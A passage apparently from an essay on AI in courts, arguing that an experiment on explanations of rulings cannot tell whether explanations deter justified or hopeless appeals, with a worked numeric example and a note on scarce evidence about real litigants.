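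But the groups differed only in the explanation they received, and the release doesn't mention any variation in whether the ruling was right or the explanation was accurate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether explanations discouraged hopeless appeals, justified ones or both, and a false explanation might convey as much respect as a true one.

Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, and that half of each group would appeal without an explanation. If an explanation reduces this to 40% in both groups, there will be 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings and 10 fewer against wrong ones. Those ten people lose their chance of a remedy because the explanation reassured them. A court that judged its explanations by how many appeals they prevented would count all 100 as successes.

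An explanation that helped people review a ruling would discourage appeals against sound rulings and encourage appeals against unsound ones. If the accused in the phone case learned that the prediction of robbery depended on "central station", he should trust it less and be more likely to appeal. A fluent explanation that cited the push could make him trust the prediction more and be less likely to appeal, even if the classifier had ignored the push. To find out which effect an explanation has, researchers would need to repeat the Dublin experiment with correct and incorrect rulings, and with faithful and unfaithful explanations of each.

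Real litigants may also behave differently from people imagining a case, because they have money or liberty at stake and sometimes a lawyer to advise them. Evidence about them is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in UK justice, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected an individual whose case went through it. Existing evaluations mostly rely on what the systems' operators report about time saved and their satisfaction with the output.
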